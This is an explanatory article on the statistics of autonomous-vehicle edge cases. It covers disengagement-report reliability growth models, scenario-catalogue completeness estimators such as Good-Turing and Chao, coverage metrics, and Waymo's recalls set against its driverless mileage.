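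An excerpt from the same paper, posted a week earlier, discusses the method under its aerospace name, fly-fix-fly. According to the excerpt, the method can improve safety, especially when engineers start with a rigorously designed system that is already nearly perfect. The excerpt criticizes the argument that a vehicle must be safe because the developer has fixed everything that went wrong. On that reasoning, no failure counts against the vehicle as long as someone can explain it as fixed or impossible to reproduce. To make the argument credible, the developer would have to find the root cause of essentially every failure, show that the diagnosis was right, and show that testing had already exposed a large enough share of the possible failures. The developer can't meet the last condition when the possible failures have a heavy tail.

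Faulty fixes undo far more of the benefit of testing in world B than in world A. A successful fix in world B removes one surprise per 100 billion miles. If one fix in a thousand introduces a new fault that arrives once per 100 million miles, the harm cancels the benefit of the other 999. In world A, the same error rate would cancel only a thousandth of the benefit. Further testing can find the new faults, and Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a faulty fix makes little difference to their limit in the long run. But their argument requires plenty of testing after the fix, and in world B another fix always follows within a few million miles.

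Restarting the mileage count after each fix also affects the two worlds differently. To show with 95% confidence that an unchanged vehicle meets fewer than one surprise per 100 million miles, a developer needs 300 million miles without a surprise. In world A, a developer who has already driven a billion miles and fixed the surprises found along the way would almost certainly succeed. In world B, the vehicle would meet about 300 surprises over that distance, and each would lead to a fix and a new count. The fly-fix-fly excerpt allows some earlier miles to carry over if the developer supplies an engineering analysis that justifies it.

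Passing a repeated test is even weaker evidence. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) use the software-testing term "pesticide paradox" for what happens when engineers debug a system until it passes a fixed set of tests. The system is free of the bugs those tests can find, but it may still fail in situations that differ only slightly from them. Driving the same streets after every update carries some of the same risk.

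This does not rule out drive-fail-fix for a vehicle whose remaining surprises are already rare enough in total. As Koopman wrote in 2026, safety never required catching every edge case, only enough of them for the public to accept the remaining risk. He thinks robotaxis have not reached that point and that reaching it is "easily a decade away", if possible at all. He bases this on recent incidents and the variety of the world, not on a measurement of the tail.

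### Fixes that cover many situations

Koopman's example assumes that each surprise needs a separate fix, but in a system that learns from data, one fix may cover many surprises. Retraining on a few unusual vehicles might teach the system to give room to any odd-shaped object in the road, including thousands that it has never encountered. If so, the 100,000 surprises of world B represent fewer than 100,000 edge-case types, because a type includes everything that one fix would cover.

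The effect can be large. Suppose that every fix in world B covers the same number of surprises, with no overlap:

| Surprises covered by one fix | Edge-case types in world B | Types found in a billion miles | Miles per remaining surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 995 | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 952 | 1.11 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 632 | 2.72 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | nearly 100 | 22 billion |

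If each fix resolves 1,000 surprises, world B turns into world A, but if each resolves only ten, a billion miles of driving still achieves little. The dispute over drive-fail-fix is therefore partly about how far a typical fix generalises.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives some reason for optimism. It accepts that driving conditions have a long and possibly heavy tail, but notes that a rare case need not be difficult, even if nobody met it during development. For example, a vehicle may handle a lorry painted like a giraffe well because the lorry is still recognisable. Rare cases that the vehicle handles well do not count as edge cases, however many there are.

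Learned systems can also fail to generalise where a person would expect them to. In his 2018 talk, Koopman showed examples of a neural network that recognised a bus in one image but missed it in another, although the images differed so little that he had to magnify the difference. Other perception systems missed a person standing next to a light pole, or a cyclist in front of a dark vehicle. If the fix for a light pole does not help with a signpost, what looked like one type of surprise is actually many types.

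Fixing one case can also cause errors in another. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on an ordinary stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The vehicle should stop for both, but it should stay stopped for the worker until the sign is turned. Training it to wait whenever someone is touching the pole would fix the second case but make it wait needlessly in the first. Retraining cannot fix some cases. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* gives the example of a pedestrian so hidden that a single kind of sensor may not provide enough information to learn from.

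### Evidence for a heavy tail

Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and published data have not settled whether surprises follow that distribution. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes a Waymo data set of rare driving situations, reports a search through 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automated filters selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total. This shows that such situations are rare as a group, but not whether they belong to twenty types that recur or to a thousand that each appeared once or twice.

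*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) examines the part of a vehicle's acceleration that a driving model fails to predict. Large deviations from the model's predictions follow a power law in data from both human and automated driving, and a simulator that includes them produces crash rates close to real ones. This is evidence that driving behaviour has a heavy tail, with extreme manoeuvres more common than they would be under a bell curve. It doesn't show that these manoeuvres have many different causes, because thousands of them could share one.

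Repeats would be more informative. In world A, 100 million miles brings about 100 arrivals from 63 types, so 37 are repeats. In world B, the same distance also brings about 100 arrivals, but almost certainly no repeats. A developer could expect the first repeat after about 13 million miles in world A and about 400 million in world B. To notice a repeat, the developer has to keep recording situations that the vehicle now handles, because a type that engineers have fixed no longer causes a failure.

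Growth in the total number of types found can also suggest how heavy the tail is. If a fleet found 100 types in its first million miles, then by 100 million miles it would have found about 1,000 under a power law with a = 0.5, and close to 10,000 if nearly everything it met was new. For this comparison to work, the fleet would have to drive comparable routes throughout and keep the same rule for what counts as one type, because splitting categories more finely over time makes the tail look heavier than it is.

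A developer can test how far fixes generalise by setting aside some recorded examples before retraining. If a fix for a mattress on the motorway also works for ladders and loose tyres that were left out of the training data, it covers more than the situation that prompted it. The developer can then check whether the surprise rate on the road falls by more than the fixed situations accounted for. In world B, if fixes did not generalise, a thousand of them would reduce the rate by only 1%, far too little for road testing to detect.

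## Failure rates in California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies testing autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report disengagements, which occur when control passes from the software to a human driver. Statisticians have fitted curves to these reports to see how quickly the vehicles improve with testing. Disengagements per mile fell steeply in the early years and more slowly afterwards. The curves are a poor guide to how many types of edge case remain, because the reports count every event, including repeats of a known problem.

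### What companies had to report

A company had to report a disengagement if the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Its annual report gave the date, location and cause of each one, and each vehicle's monthly mileage in autonomous mode. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not ask about simulation, private tracks or testing in other states. It also exempted vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which companies need for commercial service. A company's best-tested vehicles could therefore drop out of the record once they entered service.

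The California DMV has changed what companies must report. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that companies were overreporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. Under new rules the state approved on 28 April 2026, they must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The DMV's February proposal defined hard braking as deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, slowing the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Some rules applied immediately and others phase in over several months, according to CDLLife's *California's new AV rules give police power to cite driverless vehicles* (2026).

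The new figures will not continue the old series. A company could report far fewer events simply because routine takeovers no longer count.

### The first million miles

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) was the first large study of the records. It analysed 5,328 disengagements by 144 vehicles over 1,116,605 miles from September 2014 to November 2016. It plotted each car's disengagements per mile against the company's cumulative mileage on logarithmic scales and found a strong negative correlation of −0.87.

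Part of that correlation reflects differences between companies. Waymo drove about 95% of the miles and had 9% of the disengagements, so the pooled data would slope downwards even if no company had improved. But Waymo's median disengagement rate per car also fell nearly eightfold over the three calendar years covered.

Companies with high disengagement rates tended to improve most over a given distance. Banerjee and colleagues took this as a sign that some early fixes were "low-hanging fruit". After a million miles, Waymo's rate was still not close to levelling off near zero. The study described these trends but did not test whether they could predict later reports.

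### Fitting a reliability growth model

An analyst can use a reliability growth model to turn such a record into a forecast. The analyst plots cumulative failures against miles driven. A constant failure rate gives a straight line, while a falling rate gives a curve that flattens. The analyst chooses a family of curves and fits one to the data. The slope at the end of the fitted curve is the current failure rate, and extending the curve forecasts the next failures.

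The choice of family matters because some curves level off at a fixed total and others keep climbing. Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, compared one of each. The Gompertz curve levels off. The Musa-Okumoto model assumes that each failure lowers the failure rate by the same proportion, which gives

Failures by m miles = (1/θ) ln(1 + Λ₀θm)

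where Λ₀ is the failure rate at the start and θ sets how quickly it falls. This curve never levels off, though each further failure takes longer to arrive.

Merkel fitted both models to about 1.4 million Waymo miles and 141,000 miles from Cruise, General Motors' autonomous-vehicle company. The Musa-Okumoto curve had less than half the error of the Gompertz curve for both companies. He then fitted the models to the first two-thirds of the months and compared their forecasts with the rest. The Gompertz model produced no plausible fit. The Musa-Okumoto forecasts were broadly right, though Waymo had more disengagements than predicted and Cruise had fewer.

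A worked example shows how much a longer forecast depends on the model. Waymo's first two reports to the DMV contain 341 disengagements in 424,332 miles and 123 in the next 635,868. The average distance between disengagements thus rose from 1,244 miles to 5,170. With m in millions of miles, a Musa-Okumoto curve through the two cumulative totals is

Disengagements = 143.3 ln(1 + 23.1m)

Its slope at the end of the second report is one disengagement per 7,700 miles, so it forecasts about 12 in the next 100,000 miles. A power law, the kind of curve used earlier for the discovery of new types, fits the same two totals with

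Disengagements = 455 m^0.336

Later records provide a test. Waymo had driven about 1.4 million miles in California by the end of November 2017, and it drove another 2.71 million over the following two years:

| Forecast made from the first two reports | Disengagements in the later 2.71 million miles |
|---|---|
| Rate stays at the second report's average | 524 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 151 |
| Power law | 222 |
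| Actual number | 224 |

Waymo clearly kept improving, but the Musa-Okumoto forecast was a third too low. The power law's forecast was nearly perfect, partly by luck. Each curve has two parameters, so it was bound to fit the two early data points exactly. Chance alone could easily have added or removed eleven disengagements in the second report, which would have moved the power-law forecast to about 250 or 196, respectively.

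The choice of model also affects how much more driving an improvement seems to require. A tenfold cut in the disengagement rate takes about 32 times the mileage under the power law, but only about ten times under the Musa-Okumoto curve.

Plots of cumulative failures can make a poor forecast look good. The Musa-Okumoto forecast missed 73 of the 224 later disengagements, but those 73 were only about a tenth of Waymo's cumulative total by then. Comparing the forecast with the new failures alone is a better way to tell whether the vehicle is still improving.

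In 2019, Zhao and colleagues took a more cautious approach, applying several growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements. After each disengagement, they used every model to predict the median distance to the next, then compared the predictions with the actual distances. Most models gave distances that were consistently too long or too short. Correcting each model for its past errors brought the predictions closer together, and the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

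Even an accurate model cannot show that the newest version of the software is reliable, because its forecast would not reflect a bad update until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider these models useful for managing a test programme but unsuitable for deciding whether a vehicle meets a strict safety requirement.

### Did the early trend continue?

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses the date of each disengagement and each vehicle's mileage to model how the rate per mile changed from day to day in the reports from December 2017 to November 2019. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reanalyses the same records by company and month.

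| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles at start and end (Hong and colleagues) | Monthly change in rate (Pan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1%, could be zero |
| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 10 to 0.1 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.6 throughout | +0.8%, could be zero |

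Cruise's failure rate fell in both analyses. Pony AI's fell a hundredfold, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because all its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. Zoox drove too few miles for its flat trend to be strong evidence that it failed to improve.

The evidence that Waymo improved within these two years is weaker. The parameters Hong and colleagues published for Waymo's best-fitting standard curve imply about 0.08 disengagements per 1,000 miles at the start, 0.09 after eight months and 0.06 at the end. Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements were independent and random. Their 95% range for the change over the two years, which allows for this extra variation, runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. They advise continuing to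 monitor Waymo's rate instead of reporting progress.

The same records also do not show whether failures are running out. For Waymo, Hong and colleagues found that a Gompertz curve, which levels off, and a Musa-Okumoto curve, which keeps rising, fitted almost equally well. The curves scored 2769.70 and 2769.78 respectively on a standard measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Even if the Gompertz curve is right, its final total is uncertain, because the parameter that governs it has a 95% range from 56 to 188. The researchers checked the curves only against the records used to fit them, so they did not test how well the curves would predict later reports.

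In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) followed Waymo test vehicles in San Francisco that entered service between April 2019 and November 2022, and separated their disengagements by reported cause. For one group of vehicles, software disengagements rose at first and fell significantly after about six months. Disengagements caused by perception failures showed no such improvement, and their rate per mile rose once vehicles had driven more than about 18,000 miles. A power law fitted the software disengagements so poorly that the researchers considered it useless for forecasting them.

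The California DMV released the newest reports in February 2026. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the DMV's announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026). The announcement gives no total for disengagements, so it does not show whether the rate kept falling. The DMV also says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

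### Why disengagements are a poor count of edge cases

A vehicle that fails at the same roadworks ten times adds ten disengagements to the record but only one edge-case type. A few common types can therefore account for most disengagements, and fixing them can sharply cut the disengagement rate while leaving nearly all the rare types unfixed.

Many disengagements have nothing to do with unusual situations on the road. One Nissan report describes a software module that froze. Banerjee and colleagues attributed 36% of Waymo's disengagements to computing-system problems, such as faulty sensors or software crashes. They attributed another 53% to perception and recognition, but that category is too broad to be a single edge-case type. It includes failures to detect lane markings, potholes and traffic lights, which may each need a different fix.

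Companies also differed in what they treated as a reportable failure. Waymo reported 18 disengagements for each crash and the car-parts supplier Delphi reported 572, though Delphi's figure is based on a single crash. Bosch's disengagement rate more than doubled between its first two reports, from 0.67 to 1.47 per mile, but Bosch described all its disengagements as planned tests, so the increase does not necessarily mean that its vehicles had become worse.

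The presence of a test driver also changes the count. Test drivers initiated about half of Waymo's early disengagements, and the vehicles initiated the rest. Jäger and colleagues later found 14 disengagements in 1.24 million driverless miles, or one per 89,000 miles. That is more than seven times the distance Waymo's supervised vehicles averaged between disengagements in 2017–2019, but the gap does not measure how much the software improved, because a driverless vehicle has nobody at the wheel to take over as a precaution.

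A driver may also fail to intervene when the vehicle does something dangerous, so no disengagement is recorded. Merkel warns against making a low disengagement rate a condition of approval, because companies might then tell drivers not to take over in marginal cases.

The disengagement rate can change with the test route even if the vehicle does not. Companies probably begin in easy conditions and later add bad weather or heavier traffic, which can raise the rate even as the software improves. Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona towards the end of the period Merkel studied. Arizona did not require companies to disclose disengagements, but engineers presumably used what they learned there to improve the cars in California, so California mileage alone understates the testing behind the improvement.

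The reports also lacked information about software versions and updates, so Jäger and colleagues had to assume that all the vehicles in their software analysis ran the same version and received updates together. Without this information, an analyst cannot tell whether a fall in disengagements followed a particular fix, a complete rewrite or a switch to easier routes.

The reports are still useful for tracking one company's overall event rate if its routes and reporting practices stay roughly the same. Waymo's average distance between disengagements rose from 1,244 miles in its first report to about 12,100 in 2017–2019. That increase is far too large to be chance, though easier routes or different reporting may explain some of it. Merkel recommends recording the fleet's cumulative mileage at each disengagement, which would allow more reliable fits. To measure discovery as well, companies would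 have to record which disengagements shared a fix.

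## Estimating what scenario catalogues have missed

California's disengagement reports count failures without sorting them into types. Several research groups have sorted recorded traffic, whether or not anything failed, into catalogues of scenarios, such as a car cutting in, that engineers can turn into tests. Because a catalogue shows how often each kind of scenario recurs, statisticians can use it to estimate fairly well how often a new kind will turn up, but they can put only a lower limit on how many new kinds remain. Both results depend on how researchers defined the categories, and a category of traffic is not the same as an edge-case type.

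### From recorded drives to categories

*scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024) describes a public database built at RWTH Aachen University. The software follows one vehicle at a time and cuts its journey into segments at road features such as intersections. Within each segment, it looks for relations between that vehicle and another road user, such as following or crossing paths, and stores each one as a "base scenario". Recordings of 13,499 trajectories at four German intersections yielded 7,538 segments and 59,253 base scenarios. The team checked 150 of these by hand and found no errors, which by the 3/m rule puts the error rate below about 2%.

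Experts can also write the list of categories. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, defined ten and applied them to highD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six places on German motorways. They found 237,497 scenarios. The most common category, following a vehicle that holds a steady speed, had 102,308, while merging into an occupied lane had 819. A third approach uses a machine-learning algorithm to group similar stretches of traffic.

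A catalogue is more useful than the raw recordings because a recorded drive may be a poor test. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that changes lanes into a gap and ends up too close to another vehicle. A more cautious version of the software would stay in its lane, so the recording would no longer test lane changes. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that engineers must derive new test cases for each new system. If they derive those tests from a catalogue, any category missing from it goes untested.

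*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Germany's PEGASUS project developed scenario-based testing for automated driving because proving safety by distance alone was impractical. Developers who use this approach still need a rule for when to stop collecting scenarios. Hauer and colleagues point out that someone can always invent another type of scenario.

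### The coupon collector problem

Hauer and colleagues took their rule from a classic puzzle about a child collecting football stickers. If there are N stickers, all equally common, the child needs on average N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) draws to complete the set, or about 50 draws for 15 stickers. When some stickers are rarer than others, the rarest largely determine how long it takes. If type j has probability pⱼ on each draw, then

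P(every type seen after S draws) ≈ (1 − e^(−p₁S)) × (1 − e^(−p₂S)) × …

with one factor for each type. Hauer and colleagues estimated this probability by simulation, drawing scenarios at random until the set was complete and repeating the process many times.

The researchers add one hypothetical type to the calculation because the developer already has the known ones. They assign it an assumed probability, p_new, and scale the other probabilities down so that the total remains 1. The simulation then gives the number of scenarios needed to see every type, including the hypothetical one, with 95% or 99% confidence. If the real data set is larger than that and no further type has appeared, the developer can stop collecting.

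In one of their examples, an invented highway data set has 50,000 scenarios of 45 types. At 99% confidence, the rule requires 46,561 scenarios if p_new is 0.0001, so the catalogue counts as complete. Lowering p_new to 0.00001 raises the requirement to 512,982, which makes the same catalogue incomplete. The researchers acknowledge that p_new is hard to choose in advance.

A simple formula gives nearly the same answers. By the calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for death-free miles, seeing a type of probability p at least once with 95% confidence takes n scenarios, where

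n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 0.001, the formula gives 2,994 scenarios. Three of the four distributions that Hauer and colleagues tried gave between 2,991 and 3,063. The fourth gave 46,007 because it already included several scenario types with probabilities near 0.0001. Seeing all of k equally rare types takes about ln(20k)/p scenarios, which is 46,052 for five types with p = 0.0001.

### Sixty-four categories or 253

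In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to real traffic from highD. Each scenario lasts three seconds and records the positions and speeds of one vehicle and up to eight neighbours. They trained a neural network on 9,841 scenarios to compress each one into a short list of numbers and assign it to the nearest entry in a catalogue. They built catalogues with 64, 128 and 256 entries, though the network used only 253 entries in the largest.

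The table gives the number of scenarios needed to see every category, including the hypothetical new one, with 95% confidence:

| Assumed probability of a new category | Simple formula, about 3/p | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,994 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

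The 9,841 training scenarios are enough in only one case, with 64 categories and an assumed probability of 0.001. In the bottom row, the hypothetical category is so much rarer than the others that the number of categories hardly matters. The simulated figures are approximate because Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations, while meeting their accuracy target would have required trillions.

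In the top row, going from 64 to 253 categories raises the requirement ninefold, though the traffic is the same. A category that contains just one of the 9,841 scenarios has an estimated probability of about 0.0001, and seeing it again with 95% confidence takes about 29,500 more scenarios. That is close to the requirement for 128 categories, so a single nearly empty category could account for the increase.

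Hauer and colleagues found that the number of categories made no difference, but most of their invented categories were more common than the hypothetical category. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that developers should use as few categories as possible without grouping dissimilar scenarios together, but they found no reliable measure for choosing that number. With more categories, the network reproduced the original traffic more accurately but did not get better at predicting whether a vehicle would change lanes.

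They balanced their sample so that keeping lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, which makes lane changes far more frequent than on a real motorway. A category's probability in this sample is therefore not its frequency on the road.

### From scenarios back to miles

Even a scenario type with the smallest probability in the table is fairly common. De Gelder and colleagues found roughly ten scenarios per mile in highD. At that density, a type with a probability of 0.00001 would occur about once per 10,000 miles. The surprises in Koopman's world A each occur once per 100 million miles, or about once per billion scenarios. Seeing a particular one with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion scenarios, or 300 million miles, and sorting the traffic into scenarios does not reduce that distance.

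In Hauer and colleagues' example, 99% is the chance that the data would have included a type with a probability of 0.0001 or more if it existed. They overstate the result when they conclude that there is a 99% probability that no such type remains to be found. A failure-free record can be misread in the same way.

Both figures also depend on the assumptions that scenarios occur independently and that the recordings come from representative places. Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenario types found in the mountains.

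### The Good–Turing estimate

A developer can avoid choosing a hypothetical probability by looking at how many types have appeared only once. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while working on German ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in n observations, then

P(next observation is a new type) ≈ f₁/n

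Suppose a developer has sorted 10,000 scenarios into types, and 20 of those types have appeared exactly once. The estimated probability that the next scenario will be of a type not yet in the catalogue is 20/10,000, or 0.002, so the next thousand scenarios should include about two new types.

To see why this works, imagine shuffling the 10,000 observations and looking at the last one. It is new to the collection only if its type appears nowhere else, and 20 of the 10,000 observations meet that condition. The algebra is similar. A type with probability p appears exactly once in n observations with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and adding up over all types gives

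Expected f₁/n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term on the right is the chance that a type is absent from the first n − 1 observations and appears in the nth. *Forking* (2026), a machine-learning paper, uses the same identity. It is the discovery rate from the model of test miles, with scenarios in place of miles. The estimate applies to one observation earlier, which makes little difference after 10,000 observations.

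Twenty is a small count, so the estimate is uncertain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit that holds with probability 1 − δ:

Unseen probability ≤ f₁/n + (1 + √2) √(ln(4/δ)/n)

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.051, so the limit is 0.053, more than 25 times the estimate. The limit is loose because it must hold for every possible mix of common and rare types. Shrinking the second term to 0.002 would take about 6.4 million scenarios.

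### Chao's lower bound on missing types

Like the 3/m limit, the Good–Turing estimate gives the combined probability of all unseen types, but not how many there are. A probability of 0.002 could come from 20 types that each occur once in 10,000 scenarios, or from 2,000 types that each occur once in a million.

Types seen exactly twice help to tell these cases apart. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound that uses their number, f₂:

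Unseen types ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

If the developer's 10,000 scenarios include 20 types seen once and 10 seen twice, the estimate is that at least 20 types remain unseen. If only two types have been seen twice, the estimate rises to at least 100. When far more types have been seen once than twice, most of the types being found are so rare that many similarly rare ones have probably not appeared yet. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these methods to machine-learning systems in use, likewise separates estimates of the total probability of unseen types from estimates of their number.

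The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a type expected to appear x times, the chances of seeing it zero, one and two times are e^(−x), xe^(−x) and x²e^(−x)/2. Adding up each of these chances across all types gives the expected number of types seen zero times, once and twice. By the inequality, the square of the expected number seen once is at most twice the product of the other two. The two sides are equal only if every type is equally common, so when rarity varies, the expected number of unseen types is higher than the formula gives.

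Koopman's two worlds show how the estimates behave. These are the expected results after 100 million miles, if the developer keeps recording every surprise, including those already fixed:

| | World A (100 types) | World B (100,000 types) |
|---|---|---|
| Types seen once | 37 | 100 |
| Types seen twice | 18 | almost certainly none |
| Good–Turing estimate, miles per new type | 2.7 million | 1 million |
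| Chao's lower bound on unseen types | 37 | about 5,000 |
| Unseen types in fact | 37 | 99,900 |

The Good–Turing estimate matches the true rate in both worlds. Chao's formula recovers the number of unseen types in world A, where all types are equally common and some have been seen exactly twice. In world B no type has been seen exactly twice, so the usual formula would divide by zero, and the table uses a version designed for that case, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2. The result is a valid lower bound, but the true number is about 20 times as high.

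Refining the lower bound cannot turn it into an upper bound. If there were a million more types, each occurring once in a trillion scenarios, there would be only a 1% chance that any of them appeared among the developer's 10,000 scenarios, so both estimates would almost certainly stay the same.

Both methods also assume independent observations, but traffic recordings can violate that assumption and make a rare event look common. De Gelder and colleagues treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in highD as the observing vehicle in turn. If a mattress fell onto the motorway, ten drivers might react to it within a minute. A catalogue with a category for their reactions would then show ten sightings and no singleton, although there was only one mattress. Developers can avoid this by counting separate events or separate days.

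### What 100% coverage means

Coverage metrics measure how much of a required list a data set contains. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the extent to which a data set includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operating domain. Nobody has a full list of those, so a coverage percentage has to be calculated against a shorter one.

De Gelder and colleagues listed 18 tags for the highD scenarios, describing the type (car or truck), position, speed and actions of nearby vehicles. They checked whether every tag occurred at least n times in each of the ten categories. At n = 10, all 180 combinations met the requirement, so coverage was 100%. The rarest combination, a lane change with a vehicle behind while another vehicle moved right, appeared 12 times, so coverage would fall below 100% at n = 13. None of the tags described weather, light or the state of the road.

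A second metric measured the share of recorded time that fell within at least one scenario. The ten categories covered about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no nearby vehicle fitted any description, or there was no other vehicle at all. Adding a "no vehicle ahead" category would bring coverage to 100%. This would correctly account for stretches of open road, but it would add no new data and little detail about what happened during them. The researchers point out that two broad categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also cover all the recorded time.

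The team also measured whether the scenarios included each nearby vehicle. Every vehicle ahead in the same lane and within 10 metres had a main role in at least one scenario, but at 15 metres some did not. These vehicles were two places ahead, often in traffic jams, and the ten categories had no role for them. A low score on this measure gave the team something specific to investigate.

Coverage can also be high when data are missing. If the cameras fail to record one vehicle's path, data from the other vehicles may still include every tag. De Gelder and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage from completeness, which is whether the data and the scenarios include all relevant details. They leave methods for measuring completeness to future work.

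Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, show how much the coverage percentage depends on the list of scenario classes. They simulated 100 five-minute periods of urban traffic and analysed each from the viewpoint of every vehicle, which gave 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. A scheme limited to driving manoeuvres and fixed features such as lanes and signs reached 100% coverage after 12,233 segments. Their full scheme, which added other road users, traffic density, weather and time of day, reached only 26% after all 113,767 segments, with 3,702 classes still unseen. In a scheme of intermediate detail, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three-quarters of the segments.

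Some unseen classes may be impossible or of no interest, since the scheme counts combinations whether or not they occur in real traffic. The 26% therefore doesn't estimate how much of the real world the simulation covered. But the finer scheme revealed gaps that the coarser scheme's 100% figure could not show.

### Traffic categories and the causes of failure

A complete catalogue of traffic can still omit what confuses a sensor. The perception system that had trouble with yellow clothing would fail in a scene that might be catalogued as "pedestrian beside the road", along with thousands of harmless ones. Roßberg and colleagues' catalogues describe scenarios only by positions and speeds, so glare or an oddly painted lorry could not create a new category unless it changed how somebody drove. Schallau and colleagues used error-free data on every object from the simulator, which excluded perception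 errors from their analysis.

Hauer and colleagues distinguish between testing every scenario type and testing enough specific examples of each type. Their stopping rule addresses only the first. They note that adding one new object can challenge a system, and cite work on detecting kangaroos. A developer would know to add a kangaroo category only after learning that kangaroos were a problem.

Finer categories could separate more of these cases but would require more data for each. Splitting every category by weather, lighting, clothing colour and road surface would soon leave most combinations empty and make the catalogue look far less complete. Schuldes and colleagues say that a scheme's completeness can be argued for a particular use but only approximated for a whole database, because different uses need different levels of detail.

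An argument for catalogues is that they let outsiders check a claim of completeness. If a developer publishes the categories, the sorting rules and the counts, others can find the gaps, which they cannot do if the developer says only that a vehicle has "seen everything". Schallau and colleagues identified pairs of features that never occurred together, such as a yield sign and heavy traffic. They traced that gap to their maps, which had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. An engineer could then choose a different map or send a test car to a busier junction. Researchers at Aachen have modelled what collecting further scenarios would cost.

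Outsiders can also test a catalogue on fresh recordings. If 3,000 independent scenarios from a new city all fit the published categories, then with 95% confidence no more than about one in 1,000 scenarios there falls outside them. The sorting rules must be able to leave a scenario uncategorised, as de Gelder and colleagues' rules did for a quarter of the recorded time. An algorithm that always picks the nearest category would assign even an encounter with a kangaroo to an existing category, and the catalogue would still appear complete.

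## Waymo's recalls set against its driverless mileage

Unlike a catalogue of traffic, safety recalls show which scenes a vehicle handles badly, at least for failures serious enough to report. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA describing the fault and the remedy. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so its recalls are usually software updates. It filed eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026, while its driverless mileage grew from just over 10 million miles to about 350 million. Two concern freeway closures, because the first remedy did not fix the problem, and NHTSA is investigating whether the remedy in the school-bus recall also failed.

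### Eight recalls in 350 million miles

The filings do not give mileage, so most of the totals below are estimates. Waymo had driven over 10 million driverless miles when it announced its first recall. NHTSA put the total past 100 million in July 2025, growing by about 2 million a week, and Waymo counted 271.3 million through June 2026. The other figures assume steady growth between those dates and 4 million miles a week afterwards.

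| Filed | Situation | Triggering event | Vehicles | Driverless miles by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Two vehicles hit the same pickup in Phoenix, December 2023 | 444 | over 10 million |
| June 2024 | Utility pole within the roadway | Low-speed collision in a Phoenix alley, May 2024 | 672 | about 20 million |
| May 2025 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 collisions, December 2022 to December 2024 | 1,212 | about 80 million |
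| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | Vehicles drove on too early, from September 2025 | 3,067 | about 150 million |
| May 2026 | Flooded higher-speed roads | One vehicle drove on into flood water, April 2026 | 3,791 | about 240 million |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 13 vehicles entered, April and May 2026 | 3,871 | about 260 million |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents, October and November 2026 | 4,488 | about 350 million |
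| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | One collision, May 2026 | 4,488 | about 350 million |

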